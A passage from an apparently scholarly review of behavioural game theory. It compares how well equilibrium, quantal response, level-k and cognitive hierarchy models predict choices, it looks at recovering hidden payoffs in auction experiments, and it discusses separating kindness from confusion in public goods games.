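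Nash equilibrium could not be compared with the other models unmodified, because in 82% of the games at least one person took an action that every equilibrium rules out. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a chance that a player picks at random. In the best-fitting version, random choice had well over half the weight, and the model still predicted worse than every behavioural model on eight of the ten data sets.

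QRE, which relies on noise alone, predicted better than level-k and the cognitive hierarchy on about half the data sets and worse on the others. Quantal level-k, which combines noise with shallow reasoning, was the best model on the pooled data and the best or close to it on most of the separate sets. This suggests that noise and shallow reasoning describe different features of behaviour. People seem both to stop reasoning early and to make mistakes more often when those mistakes lower their payoff less.

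Quantal level-k was only slightly better than the cognitive hierarchy model at predicting any one choice. The observed choices were about 10⁹⁰ times as likely under the cognitive hierarchy model as under random guessing, and about 10¹⁰⁹ times as likely under quantal level-k. These ratios differ so much because each is the product of small advantages over more than a thousand choices.

Quantal level-k predicted well, but some of its fitted parameters were odd. It put 32% of players at level 0, choosing at random, and its level-2 players believed that level-1 players were about a third as precise as they really were. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players instead expected a mixture of careful and random opponents, which would lead to much the same behaviour. They then built a cognitive hierarchy model with logit noise and only two parameters, average depth and precision. It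 scored about 10¹¹⁰, slightly better than quantal level-k, which has five parameters.

Some of the parameters are hard to estimate precisely even with this much data. In plain level-k, the share of random players could be anywhere from 1% to 42%, because a thinking player's error looks the same as a random player's choice. The paper also reports τ, the average depth of reasoning in the noiseless cognitive hierarchy, as 0.51 to 0.59 in its introduction but 0.70 to 0.76 in its main analysis.

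### A much larger set of games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, tested the models on 2,416 games, 17 times as many as Wright and Leyton-Brown used. A computer generated the games, each with two actions per player and payoffs from 1 to 50 points. Online, 4,673 Americans each played 20 games against changing partners, making 93,460 choices in all. They saw no results until the end, so the data show how people approach a game for the first time.

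The study measures each model's completeness on a scale where 0% means it predicts no better than random guessing and 100% means it predicts as well as a neural network trained on the same choices. The network takes the eight payoffs and predicts the share of people who will choose each action, with no built-in theory of how they decide.

The table also gives each model's typical error, the square root of the mean squared error in the 2024 preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues. An error of 15 means the model's prediction of the share of people choosing an action is typically off by 15 percentage points. The QRE score also comes from the preprint. All the models listed between Nash equilibrium and the neural network allow for risk aversion.

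| Model | Completeness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0% | 29.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40.3 |
| QRE | 78% | 15.8 |
| Noisy level-1 | 82% | 14.8 |
| Noisy level-2, with a separate belief about the other player's precision | 86% | 13.5 |
| The same, with both precisions varying by game | 96% | 10.4 |
| The same, with depth varying too | 97% | 9.8 |
| Neural network | 100% | 8.5 |

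Nash equilibrium has a larger typical error than random guessing because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action, and that prediction is sometimes badly wrong. Its score of 22% (24% in the preprint) reflects only how well its predictions correlate with people's choices. It would probably have done better on a set with more of the easy games, in which both players have a dominant action, meaning one that is better whatever the other player does. Zhu and colleagues generated only three of these games of each type, compared with 22 of each type in which neither player has a dominant action.

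The neural network leaves little room for improvement. Only about 39 people made a choice in each game, so even a model that gave the true probabilities would typically miss the observed shares by 6 or 7 percentage points.

Most of the gain over the fixed models came from letting people's own precision change from game to game. In the preprint, this alone raised noisy level-2 from 86% to 94%. Letting only their beliefs about the other player's precision change gave 74%, which is worse than keeping everything fixed. Letting people's depth of reasoning vary mattered less, adding one point to the 96% model.

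### What makes a game hard

Zhu and colleagues attribute the changes in precision to the difficulty of the games. To find out what makes a game difficult, they looked for features of the payoffs that predicted the precision their model had estimated for each game. They used a form of regression called LASSO, which drops features that contribute little. The weighted sum of the remaining features is their complexity index.

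One of those features is the number of steps of reasoning needed to reach a stable choice. *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* grades its games in a similar way. In its one-step games, the player has a dominant action and can ignore her opponent. In its two-step games, the opponent has the dominant action, and the player must notice it and respond.

Another feature, excess dissimilarity, measures how much a player has to trade off. The choice is easy if one action pays 20 points and the alternative pays 15, whatever the other player does. It is harder if the first action pays 35 or 5, depending on the other player's move, and the alternative pays 10 or 20 in the same two cases. Against a random opponent, the first action is still worth 5 points more on average, but the player has to weigh a possible gain of 25 against a possible loss of 15. Excess dissimilarity is the average size of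 the two differences (20) minus the difference between the averages (5), so it is 15 for the hard choice and zero for the easy one.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,008 new players chose in 500 new games and rated how certain they were that each choice was their best. When a game had a higher index, people took longer and were less certain, and their choices depended less on the difference in expected reward. The index's correlations with time and uncertainty were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. Zhu and colleagues also fitted the models to the first experiment and tested them on the second, and the models with varying precision again did best.

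Difficulty may not fully explain the differences in precision. The two features with the largest weights in the preprint's index both compare the players' payoffs. Precision is lower when a player's highest possible payoff exceeds the other player's, and higher when some equilibrium gives both players the most they could get. But the models assume that people care only about their own points. Someone who gives up points because she is uncomfortable being far ahead would look imprecise, and when one outcome is best for both players, selfish and kind people have the same reason to aim for it. Slow, uncertain choices aren't conclusive evidence of difficulty either, since a person torn between her own interest and someone else's may also hesitate. The index explains about a third of the variation in precision, and some of what it measures could be concern for others.

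### One precision for every game

These results create a problem for an observer who estimates λ in one game and uses it in another. Suppose a selfish player has a λ of 2 in an easy game and 0.5 in a hard one. In each game she chooses between two actions, one of which earns her a point more than the other. She takes the better action 88% of the time in the easy game and 62% of the time in the hard one. Her choices in the easy game affect nobody else, so the observer correctly estimates a λ of 2 from them.

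In the hard game, the worse action gives the other player two extra points. An observer who keeps λ at 2 will conclude that the better action is worth only a quarter of a point more to her. If w is the weight she puts on the other player's payoff, then 1 − 2w = 0.25, so w is 0.375. She is selfish and found the game confusing, but she appears to value a stranger's point at more than a third of her own. If the worse action had instead taken two points from the other player, the same choices would have made her look spiteful, with a w of −0.375.

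The wrong model fits both games perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error from them. More games would help only if some were equally hard but left the other player's payoff unchanged. Changing one payoff and watching the response, the earlier remedy for confusing precision with kindness, also relies on λ staying the same. A small secret bonus is fairly safe because it leaves the rest of the game alone, but comparing two quite different games is much riskier.

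The observer also cannot let λ take any value in each game, because every new game would then add an unknown. He could tie λ to a few features of the payoffs, as the complexity index does. But Zhu and colleagues assumed that people are selfish when they estimated precision, so an observer who used their index to measure kindness would be assuming part of what he is trying to measure. A better index would come from choices that affect only the chooser, or from a model that estimates concern for others and difficulty together.

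### Where equilibrium does well

Equilibrium predicts play better once people have had practice. In reviewing earlier experiments, Nagel noted that play in a market with ten buyers and one seller began far from equilibrium and approached it over later rounds, as it did in her own game and in one about providing a public good. But play stayed away from equilibrium even with repetition in the prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times and in the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let a shared pot grow. In both, the two players can do better than they would in equilibrium by trusting each other for a while. These are also games in which an observer would particularly want to know whether people are kind, but assuming equilibrium is less reliable in them than in the games where play approached it.

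People cooperate more when they may play again, as theory predicts. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reproduces results from an earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated 9% of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, and 38% when there was a three-in-four chance of another round after each round. They cooperated only 21% of the time when they knew the game would last exactly four rounds, which was the average length of the uncertain game. An uncertain end lets players reward and punish each other indefinitely, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. However, selfish players who reasoned perfectly would never have cooperated in the four-round game.

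In some games, people play close to equilibrium from the first round. Goeree and Holt, whose data Wright and Leyton-Brown used as one of their data sets, paired games like these with slightly altered versions in which people did not play close to equilibrium. An observer who checked the equilibrium assumption in one game could therefore be wrong to rely on it in a very similar one.

Nash equilibrium seems to predict trained players better in some cases. It did unusually well on a data set whose players were senior finance and accounting students, though Wright and Leyton-Brown offer this only as a possible reason. In the beauty contests, Nagel and colleagues found that the equilibrium number, zero, was a prominent choice only among newspaper readers and game theorists. Knowing the theory doesn't guarantee playing well, since someone who names zero against ordinary players will lose. Wright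 and Leyton-Brown also cite an experiment in which Nash equilibrium described even professional game theorists' play poorly.

Repeated contests such as rock-paper-scissors also require players to be unpredictable. In the human data that Zheng and colleagues analysed, the equilibrium was to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, independently of the previous round. For 36 of the 90 people, the next move depended detectably on whether they had just won, lost or tied. An observer who only counts actions may miss this, because the overall frequencies can match an equilibrium even when the sequence of moves does not.

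### Models that learn from data

If a neural network predicts people best, an observer might want to use one as his behavioural model and search for the payoffs that would make it predict the choices he saw. This might recover an unknown money payoff in a game like those the network was trained on. It would not reveal what people care about, because the network links money directly to choices. If most people in the training data were a little kind, the network would predict kind choices without separating kindness from risk aversion or confusion.

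Combining a network with a theory keeps the terms that an observer wants to estimate, and may help predictions carry over to new settings. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) describes BEAST-GB, which adds machine learning to the behavioural theory BEAST. BEAST-GB generalised to unfamiliar experiments better than direct extrapolation from earlier data. The 97% model of Zhu and colleagues is a similar hybrid. Its networks set the precision and depth for each game, and the rest of the model stays readable.

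The language models tested so far are doubtful substitutes for human players, although they have also learned from a great deal of human behaviour. Zheng and colleagues tested six of them in the rock-paper-scissors and prisoner's dilemma experiments. The models used human shortcuts, such as changing strategy after a loss, but more rigidly than people do. Against a simple program that kept its move after losing and switched after winning, people finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead, while the language models finished 6.4 behind. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which newer systems have replaced, so the exact results may no longer hold.

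### From predicting actions to recovering payoffs

All these comparisons use known payoffs to predict which actions people will take. A small error in predicting actions can become a large error when inferring payoffs from actions. Suppose 80% of people choose an action and a model given the true payoffs predicts 66.5%. That error of 13.5 percentage points is typical of the best fixed model in the table. To make the model predict 80%, an observer would have to infer a difference in reward between the two actions twice as large as the true one.

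Two models can also predict behaviour about equally well but imply different payoffs. QRE's typical error is only a point higher than noisy level-1's. Yet in the Selten and Chmura session, with λ at 1, QRE came close to Row's true payoff while noisy level-1 overshot it by nearly half, probably because the players had had time to learn what to expect.

The games are also simpler than most social life. Zhu and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, possible outcomes and other people's intentions are often unclear, so a table of payoffs leaves much out. Even in the laboratory, researchers need a different test to find out which model recovers payoffs. They hide a known payoff from each model and check how close its estimate comes.

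## Laboratory games with hidden payoffs: which model recovers the truth

In an auction experiment, the experimenter tells each bidder what the item is worth to her and pays her that amount, minus her bid, if she wins. A researcher can estimate these values from the bids alone under several behavioural models, then compare each set of estimates with the assigned values.

The test is limited because the experimenter controls the payoff but not what else a player values. If the thrill of winning is worth $2 to a bidder, she bids as if the item were worth $2 more than its assigned value. An observer who infers the higher value is right about what she wants, but the test counts the inference as a $2 error.

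### Bids that are too high

Bajari and Hortacsu ran this test on first-price auctions from an experiment that Dyer, Kagel and Levin published in 1989. The bidders were eighteen MBA students at the University of Houston, in three sessions of six. Before each auction, every student drew a value between $0 and $30, with all amounts equally likely, then wrote down one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six. Because each student made both bids for the same item, any difference between them reflects only the number of rivals. A coin toss decided the number of bidders. Afterwards, the experimenters wrote all the bids and values on a blackboard.

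In equilibrium, risk-neutral players would bid about 67% of their value with three bidders and 83% with six. The students bid more, about 81% and 87% respectively.

An observer who assumes equilibrium will overestimate the values behind these high bids. If everyone bids 81% of a value between $0 and $30, the bids are spread evenly from $0 to $24.30. With three bidders, the auction formula then estimates each value as 1.5 times the bid. A student with a value of $20 bids $16.20, and the observer infers $24.30, which is 22% too high. With six bidders, the formula multiplies each bid by only 1.2. The same student bids $17.40, and the observer infers $20.88, which is 4% too high.

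This arithmetic implies that with three bidders, the observer would infer that about 18% of values were above $30, when none were. The results match this well. Bajari and Hortacsu found that with three bidders, the largest gap between the inferred and true distributions was 18 percentage points, too large to be chance. With six bidders it was 5 points, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the two distributions were the same.

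They also compared how far bids fell below values (shading). For three bidders, they report estimated shading of 18% and true shading of 30%, but they seem to have swapped the labels. Their regressions show students bidding about 81% of their value, so true shading was about 19%. The formula would give an estimate of about 30%, because with three bidders and evenly spread bids it always gives one third, however much people actually shade.

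### Five models of the same bidders

Bajari and Hortacsu estimated the values under five models. The table gives the average gap between the inferred and true cumulative distributions, in percentage points.

| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, identical bidders | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Equilibrium, bidders may differ | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Equilibrium, risk-averse bidders | 1.6 | 1.8 |
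| Learning from past bids | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| QRE | 11.8 | 10.5 |

Allowing bidders to differ made the estimates much better with three bidders and slightly worse with six. Bajari and Hortacsu found this improvement by accident and say they have no deep explanation for it. They suggest that some students may have enjoyed winning more than others. One student bid about 90% of his value with three bidders, and the values they inferred for him were 23% too high. If he enjoyed winning that much, the higher figure could be an accurate estimate of his reward.

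The improvement may instead come from counting the wrong number of rivals. In the working paper's regressions, the values inferred by this model averaged about 1.25 times the bids with three bidders and 1.23 times with six. Evenly spread bids should give 1.5 and 1.2. A multiple of 1.25 would fit an auction with four rivals, but bidders in the three-bidder auctions had only two. The calculation could produce such a low figure if it included all five of the other students in the session instead of the two who would compete. The paper does not specify which rivals it included. If it included all five, one error offset another, and the improvement is little evidence about whether bidders differ.

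The risk-averse model came closest to the true values on this measure, but only because Bajari and Hortacsu took the risk-aversion coefficient from outside the data. When they estimated it from the bids alone, they got impossible results in two of the three sessions, including coefficients that implied values below the students' own bids. They therefore set the coefficient to 0.5, a typical figure from earlier experiments. For the student who bids $16.20 against two rivals, the model then infers a value of 1.25 times the bid, or $20.25, which is almost exactly right.

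Risk aversion may still be the wrong explanation for the high bids. When Bajari and Hortacsu used the true values to estimate each student's risk aversion, the average was about 0.5 from the three-bidder bids but only 0.2 from the six-bidder bids. A student's attitude to risk is unlikely to change between two bids she writes down together. An observer can therefore recover the payoffs quite accurately but misunderstand why people bid as they do.

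The learning model assumes that each student best-responds to the bids she has already seen on the blackboard. Its estimates of the students' values were too low with three bidders and too high with six. The students' bids did not follow the history of their session as closely as the model requires.

### Why quantal response failed in the auction

QRE had the largest error with six bidders and the second largest with three. Bajari and Hortacsu assumed that values lay between an unknown lower and upper limit, and estimated those limits together with the precision λ. The true limits were $0 and $30, but their estimates were $2.31 and $38.12 with three bidders, and $8.44 and $31.21 with six.

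The lower limit was wrong because bidders with low values have almost nothing at stake. If six people play the equilibrium, a bid of $5 beats all five rivals about once in 3,000 auctions. A student with a value of $1 who bids $5 would lose $4 if she won, but her expected loss is about a tenth of a cent. Under the logit response, she is therefore almost as likely to bid $5 as $1, but nobody in the experiment bid more than their value.

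The same flatness makes it hard to infer a bidder's value from a low bid. At the precision Bajari and Hortacsu estimated for six bidders, someone with a value of $8.44 is about equally likely to bid any amount from nothing to $10. The model can therefore explain many low bids even if no one has a low value, which leaves the lower limit poorly determined.

Noise also does little to explain why people bid too much. The upper limit of $38.12 with three bidders is close to the $36.45 that exact equilibrium would imply if everyone bid 81% of their value. QRE allows mistakes in either direction, but most of these students bid too much.

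The precision also changed with the number of bidders, from 6.2 with three to 5.0 with six. If λ were the same in both games, the model would predict larger errors with six bidders, because each bidder has less to gain. In equilibrium, a student with a value of $24 expects to gain about $5.12 against two rivals but $1.31 against five. Yet the students' bids were on average $2.55 away from equilibrium with three bidders and $0.94 away with six. Bajari and Hortacsu suggest that people who know they are unlikely to win bid close to their value, which is close to the equilibrium bid when there are many rivals.

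Goeree, Holt and Palfrey reported in 2002 that QRE combined with risk aversion explained bids in first-price auctions well. They knew the bidders' values and estimated only QRE's precision parameter and the bidders' risk aversion. When Bajari and Hortacsu tried to infer the values too, the same combination fitted extremely poorly. A model that explains choices well when payoffs are known may therefore be of little use for inferring unknown payoffs.

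### Using the overbidding itself

*Robust Inference in First-Price Auctions* (Grundl and Zhu, 2019) later analyzed the same data without choosing a single explanation. It starts from the finding that people in auction experiments usually bid more than equilibrium predicts. In the Houston data, 91% of bids in three-bidder auctions and 74% in six-bidder auctions were above the equilibrium level.

If people bid more than the equilibrium predicts but never more than their value, the bid is a lower limit on the value and the equilibrium formula gives an upper limit. The student who bids $16.20 against two rivals must then have a value between $16.20 and $24.30. If the distribution of values is the same whatever the number of bidders, the three-bidder and six-bidder auctions can be combined by comparing bids of the same rank. The corresponding six-bidder bid of $17.40 gives limits of $17.40 and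 $20.88, which are tighter on both sides and still include the true value of $20.

Grundl and Zhu report that the distribution of values in the experimental data fell within their limits, even though some students with low values bid less than equilibrium predicts. The observer doesn't need to know whether people overbid because they dislike risk, enjoy winning or misjudge their rivals, but must assume that they overbid outside the laboratory too. Grundl and Zhu consider this plausible, but concede that no field data can confirm it directly because nobody observes the values.

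### Hiding payoffs in repeated games

Nisan and Noti tested models of noisy choice and learning on games that people played many times. They used all 108 sessions of Selten and Chmura's experiment, which covered 12 games with two actions per player. In each session, they hid the eight payoffs one at a time and tried to recover each from the other payoffs and the frequency of each outcome. They compared exact equilibrium, minimum regret and their own quantal regret method, which averages over possible payoffs and gives less weight to those that imply more regret.

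They also used their own experiment on advertising auctions, with 120 participants in groups of five. Each group played 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, for five advertising slots that attracted different numbers of clicks. Each participant's value per click was fixed at 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Participants could change their bids at any time.

Half the groups used a pricing rule called VCG, which charges each bidder for the harm her presence does to the others. Under this rule, bidding one's true value is always best, so an observer who assumes equilibrium can take a participant's average bid as her value. The other groups used GSP, which is common in search advertising and charges each bidder according to the next bid below hers. Bidding one's true value is not always best under GSP, and the auction has several equilibria. Nisan and Noti therefore tried two equilibrium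 methods, one that assumes a particular equilibrium and one that assumes each bidder best-responds to the range of bids she faces.

The table gives the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. Errors are in payoff points for the two-action games and in coins for the auctions.

| Data | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
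| Advertising auctions, VCG | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Advertising auctions, GSP | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Quantal regret was the most accurate in all three cases. In the two-action games, it estimated 82% of the payoffs to within 3 points of their true values, compared with 69% for equilibrium. It also had the smallest error in 11 of the 12 games. In the remaining game, all three methods were off by about a point.

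In the two-action games, minimum regret was hardly better than equilibrium, and its small advantage came from rounding payoffs to whole numbers. Without rounding, the two methods agree in such games. Assuming that people learn therefore did not improve the estimates in these games, but allowing them to learn imperfectly did.

Equilibrium's failure under VCG is striking because participants did not have to predict anyone else's bids to play well. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, had already found that bids never settled in either kind of auction, and that participants changed their bids more often as the session went on, even when they knew their own values. Only 13% of the GSP auctions fitted the first equilibrium method before the researchers adjusted the bids.

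Some participants were not told their values and had to work them out from their earnings, which made those values harder for the observer to infer too. Under GSP, the error of quantal regret was 3.7 coins for participants who knew their values and 6.2 for those who didn't.

### Bidders with low values

In that earlier evaluation, Nisan and Noti used the second half of each session, after participants had had time to learn. Every method they tried had an overall error of between 23% and 31% of the true value, and much of this came from bidders with low values. By then, the bidders with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have given them, while those with the lowest value lost more than half of what they could have earned.

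The experimenters assigned values at random, so the low-value bidders were no less capable than the others. Nisan and Noti suggest that they found it frustrating to play well, because a bidder with a low value should usually accept a slot with few clicks. Many of them kept bidding too much to try to win a better slot.

An observer who takes these bids at face value will overestimate how much low-value bidders care about clicks. Under GSP, minimum regret estimated the lowest value at 137% of its true level on average, or about 29 coins for a true value of 21. Under VCG, it also underestimated the highest value. The method therefore made the bidders look more alike than they were. Correcting for this bias improved the estimates considerably, but Nisan and Noti calculated the correction from the true values, which an observer of real auctions would not have.

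### How much the prior range contributes

Quantal regret averages over a range of possible values, which Nisan and Noti set to the whole numbers from 1 to 60 for the advertising auctions. An observer who ignored the bids and guessed the midpoint of 30.5 for everyone would have an error of 8.8 coins. This error is smaller than that of either equilibrium method under GSP, though larger than that of minimum regret and much larger than that of quantal regret. The midpoint does so well partly by luck, because the true values averaged 33.

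In the advertising auctions, quantal regret does not seem to do well mainly because it pulls estimates towards the middle of a convenient range. A bidder with a low value usually gets a slot with few clicks. Had her value been even lower, bidding as she did would have cost her little, but had it been much higher, she would have missed many profitable clicks. Her regret rises slowly below the value that minimises it and steeply above, so the average moves down. For a bidder with a high value, the average moves up.

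Both movements are usually away from the midpoint and towards the truth. Under VCG, the average error fell from 8.7 coins with minimum regret to 3.8 with quantal regret for bidders with a value of 21, and from 5.8 to 3.0 for those with a value of 45. It rose only for bidders with a value of 33, from 4.2 to 5.0, and those with a value of 39, from 2.2 to 2.5.

The range still affects how far the estimates move. If Nisan and Noti had allowed values up to 200, the estimates for the highest bidders would probably have risen too far, because their regret increases only slowly above the minimum. In the two-action games, they used a range of 0 to 22, which they describe as quite accurate. They found that the method still worked with less accurate ranges, but that a higher λ then worked better because it gives less weight to unlikely payoffs.

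Averaging is also less useful when the observer has better information. In half of the two-action games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. An observer who uses this fact can infer each hidden payoff from both players' behaviour. When Nisan and Noti did this, minimum regret's error fell to 1.66, compared with 1.94 for quantal regret and 2.35 for equilibrium.

Selten and Chmura's two-action games are the fairer test of the method, because Nisan and Noti did not design it around them. When they proposed using the whole regret curve, they had already studied the advertising auctions and knew that regret rose unevenly in that data. The method's advantage in both datasets also held over a wide range of λ, so it did not depend on a lucky choice of value.

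### Why the studies disagree

Bajari and Hortacsu concluded that rational models recovered values better than behavioural ones, whereas Nisan and Noti found that equilibrium-based estimation did worst. Their results conflict less than their conclusions. In both auction experiments, simple equilibrium methods overestimated the values of people who bid too much. The researchers disagree mainly about how to correct for this, and tested different corrections on different kinds of data.

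In the Houston auctions, students drew a new value each time, so the observer saw only one bid per value for each number of bidders. Nisan and Noti's method, quantal regret, needs a long record of choices made with the same value, so it couldn't be applied to the Houston data in its usual form. Their advertising auctions provide such a record, with 1,500 auctions for each participant, but they did not test QRE on it. Equilibrium was the only approach that both studies tested.

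The studies also measured success differently. Bajari and Hortacsu compared the distribution of inferred values with the true distribution. If an observer overestimates one bidder's value by $5 and underestimates another's by $5, the inferred distribution may still look right. Nisan and Noti compared each estimate with the payoff it was meant to recover, so such errors could not cancel out. This measure is more relevant to an observer who wants to know what a particular person cares about.

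The models also differed in how much they had to estimate from the data. QRE had to estimate both the values and the precision from the bids. Nisan and Noti set the λ of quantal regret by a rule of thumb and supplied a range of possible payoffs. Bajari and Hortacsu likewise took the coefficient for their risk-averse model of the Houston auctions from earlier experiments. In both studies, the most accurate model used outside information about how people behave, which fits the theoretical result that choices alone cannot separate people's rewards from their errors. The studies therefore do not show that equilibrium is generally better or worse than noisy choice as a basis for inference.

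### Predicting behaviour under new rules

Economists often want to know hidden payoffs so that they can predict what people will do when the rules change. Salz and Vespa (2019), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, tested this use with participants who played a simple game in which firms enter and leave a market. They estimated the payoffs by assuming a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which each firm responds to the current state of the market but not to how its rivals behaved earlier. They then used the estimates to predict play under different conditions and compared the predictions with how people played under those conditions.

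Salz and Vespa were mainly concerned about collusion. Firms may hold back because they expect rivals to punish them for competing, but a Markov-perfect equilibrium rules out punishments that depend on past behaviour. An observer who assumes this equilibrium may therefore mistake the effect of a threat for a feature of the payoffs, just as an observer of a repeated prisoner's dilemma might mistake it for kindness. Salz and Vespa found that the resulting prediction errors were modest in most cases.

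The published version, Salz and Vespa (2020), reports that inertia, people's tendency to keep doing what they did before, is another departure from equilibrium that can cause large errors. Suppose, for example, that entering a market costs nothing and earns nothing, but only 12% of the firms outside it enter each round. An observer who assumes a logit response with a λ of 1 will infer a hidden entry cost of about 2 points, since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, and predict that a subsidy of 2 points would persuade half of those firms to enter. If most firms stay out because they rarely reconsider, the subsidy will have much less effect.

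## Laboratory games that separate kindness from confusion

A firm that stays out of a market through inertia appears to face an entry cost. Similarly, a person who gives money away by mistake appears kind. Economists have studied mistaken giving mainly in the public goods game, where a selfish player who understands the rules gives nothing, but real players usually give a lot.

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) had people play in groups of five, with 60 tokens each. A player earned 1 cent for each token she kept, while each token she put into a common pool earned every player, including her, half a cent. Giving a token therefore cost her half a cent and earned the other four 2 cents in total. Each player earned $1.50 if everyone gave everything and 60 cents if everyone gave nothing, but whatever the others did, a player earned the most by giving nothing.

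An observer who assumes that players best-respond has to explain any gift by kindness. If w is the weight a player puts on a cent for someone else, she gives only when 2w is at least 0.5, so every giver must have a w of at least 0.25. Anyone who gives some of her tokens but not all must have a w of exactly 0.25. An observer who allows for error can also attribute gifts to mistakes. A player who chose a number of tokens at random would give half of them on average, and Andreoni's players gave 56% in the first round. These errors don't cancel out, because a player whose best choice is to give nothing can only err by giving too much.

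An experimenter can tell kindness from confusion by changing the game in a way that matters only to kind people. For example, if gifts no longer help anyone, a kind person should stop giving, while a confused person may continue.

### Paying people by rank

Andreoni had 40 students play the standard game for ten rounds, with new groups each round so that nobody could build a reputation. Another 40 played the same game, but he paid them by how their earnings ranked within their group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. These payments always added up to $4, so giving could not make the group richer, and giving nothing was still the best choice. A third set of 40 saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings, which let Andreoni separate the effect of knowing one's rank from the effect of being paid by it.

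| | Share of tokens given | Share of players giving anything |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 44% | 72% |
| Rank shown, ordinary pay | 23% | 57% |
| Paid by rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni attributed the giving under rank pay to confusion, and the difference between the bottom two rows to kindness. The difference between the top two rows could reflect either, because seeing their rank might clear up people's confusion or make them more competitive. Averaging over the rounds, he concluded that 33–57% of givers were confused and 43–67% were kind.

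These percentages count people, no matter how little each gave. Applied to tokens instead, the same method attributes 28% of those given in the standard game to confusion and 23% to kindness, which leaves nearly half unexplained.

The design may also exaggerate confusion. Paying players by rank complicates the rules, and some people may be kind enough to give even when it lowers their rank. One player explained that he gave away all his tokens to "give others a chance", but the method counted him as confused.

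### Playing with computers

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) instead had 32 students each play with three computers, while 20 others played in groups of four. The 32 students knew that their partners were computers, that their own choices could not influence them, and how much the computers would give in total that round. Giving still cost half a cent per token but helped no other player, so no value of w could explain it.

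The students still gave 28.6% of their tokens when they played with computers, compared with 52.8% when they played with people. Houser and Kurzban therefore attributed 54% of the giving in the human groups to confusion. They acknowledge that some students may have given to computers to avoid looking greedy, or to save the experimenter money. But the game may also have been easier to understand with computers, in which case confusion explains more than 54% of the giving in the human groups.

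The remaining 46% is not necessarily kindness. The human groups stayed together for all ten rounds, so a selfish player had a reason to give early, to encourage the others to keep giving. Andreoni's changing groups largely removed this motive.

Later work also looked at patterns of giving. When researchers ask people how much they would give for each amount that others might give, about half are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Economists often take this as a sign of fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divided into the same types when they played with computers. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were again conditional cooperators, and these players were more likely than those who gave nothing to misunderstand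 the game. The 2016 study sorted people into types, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 54%, but it suggests that confusion could explain much of what looks like fairness.

### Habit or misunderstanding

People who understand the payoffs may still treat computers as they treat other people. Someone who matches what her colleagues contribute may do the same with a machine out of habit. Her gift to the computer would then be evidence of a social norm, and subtracting it from her gifts to people would understate how much social motives matter. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that norms may be the main reason people give to computers. They let people play only after correctly answering a quiz about the incentives, and found that just 2.5–4% still misunderstood the game.

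That figure depends on which question people are asked. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of the people in one of these experiments failed a different question, used by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, about whether the amount that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what others give. It does not, but someone might say it does if she thought her gift could influence the others in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question similar to the one Wang and colleagues used. Confused people in that study showed different patterns of giving. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with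 less instruction, so they could not show that their quiz had reduced confusion.

A more direct test is to explain the game to some people and see whether they give less. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group, and found no significant effect on giving. This is good evidence against the idea that people give only because nobody has told them the selfish choice, but weaker evidence against confusion in general, because people can read an explanation without understanding it.

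The decline in giving over a session provides another test. In Andreoni's standard game, giving fell from 56% of tokens in the first round to 27% in the last. Confused players made up 81% of givers at the start and 14% at the end, while kindness became more common until about the middle and then declined. Andreoni suggested that kind players gave up when others didn't reciprocate. Houser and Kurzban found that giving fell from 46% to 14% when people played with computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they played with other people. They concluded that falling confusion could explain the whole decline.

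Giving in public-goods games usually declines over repeated rounds. People may stop giving because others disappoint them, which requires seeing what others gave, or because they learn that giving is costly, which requires seeing their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, showed 616 participants these two kinds of information separately and found that learning from earnings mattered more. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) found that simple learning could not reproduce the usual decline. Late rounds are the better guide to kindness if people are learning the game, but they understate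 it if kind people have given up on their partners.

### Estimating kindness and noise together

An observer can also include both motives and mistakes in the model and vary the payoffs enough to measure each. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 32 students 25 tokens in each of ten versions of the game, with no feedback between versions. A token was worth 5 cents to a player who kept it. A player who gave it away got back 2 or 4 cents, so giving cost 3 cents or 1 cent, and each other player in the group received between 2 and 12 cents. Groups had two or four members. In the standard game, an observer can't tell whether people are responding to the cost of giving or to how much it helps others, because raising the return from the pool changes both.

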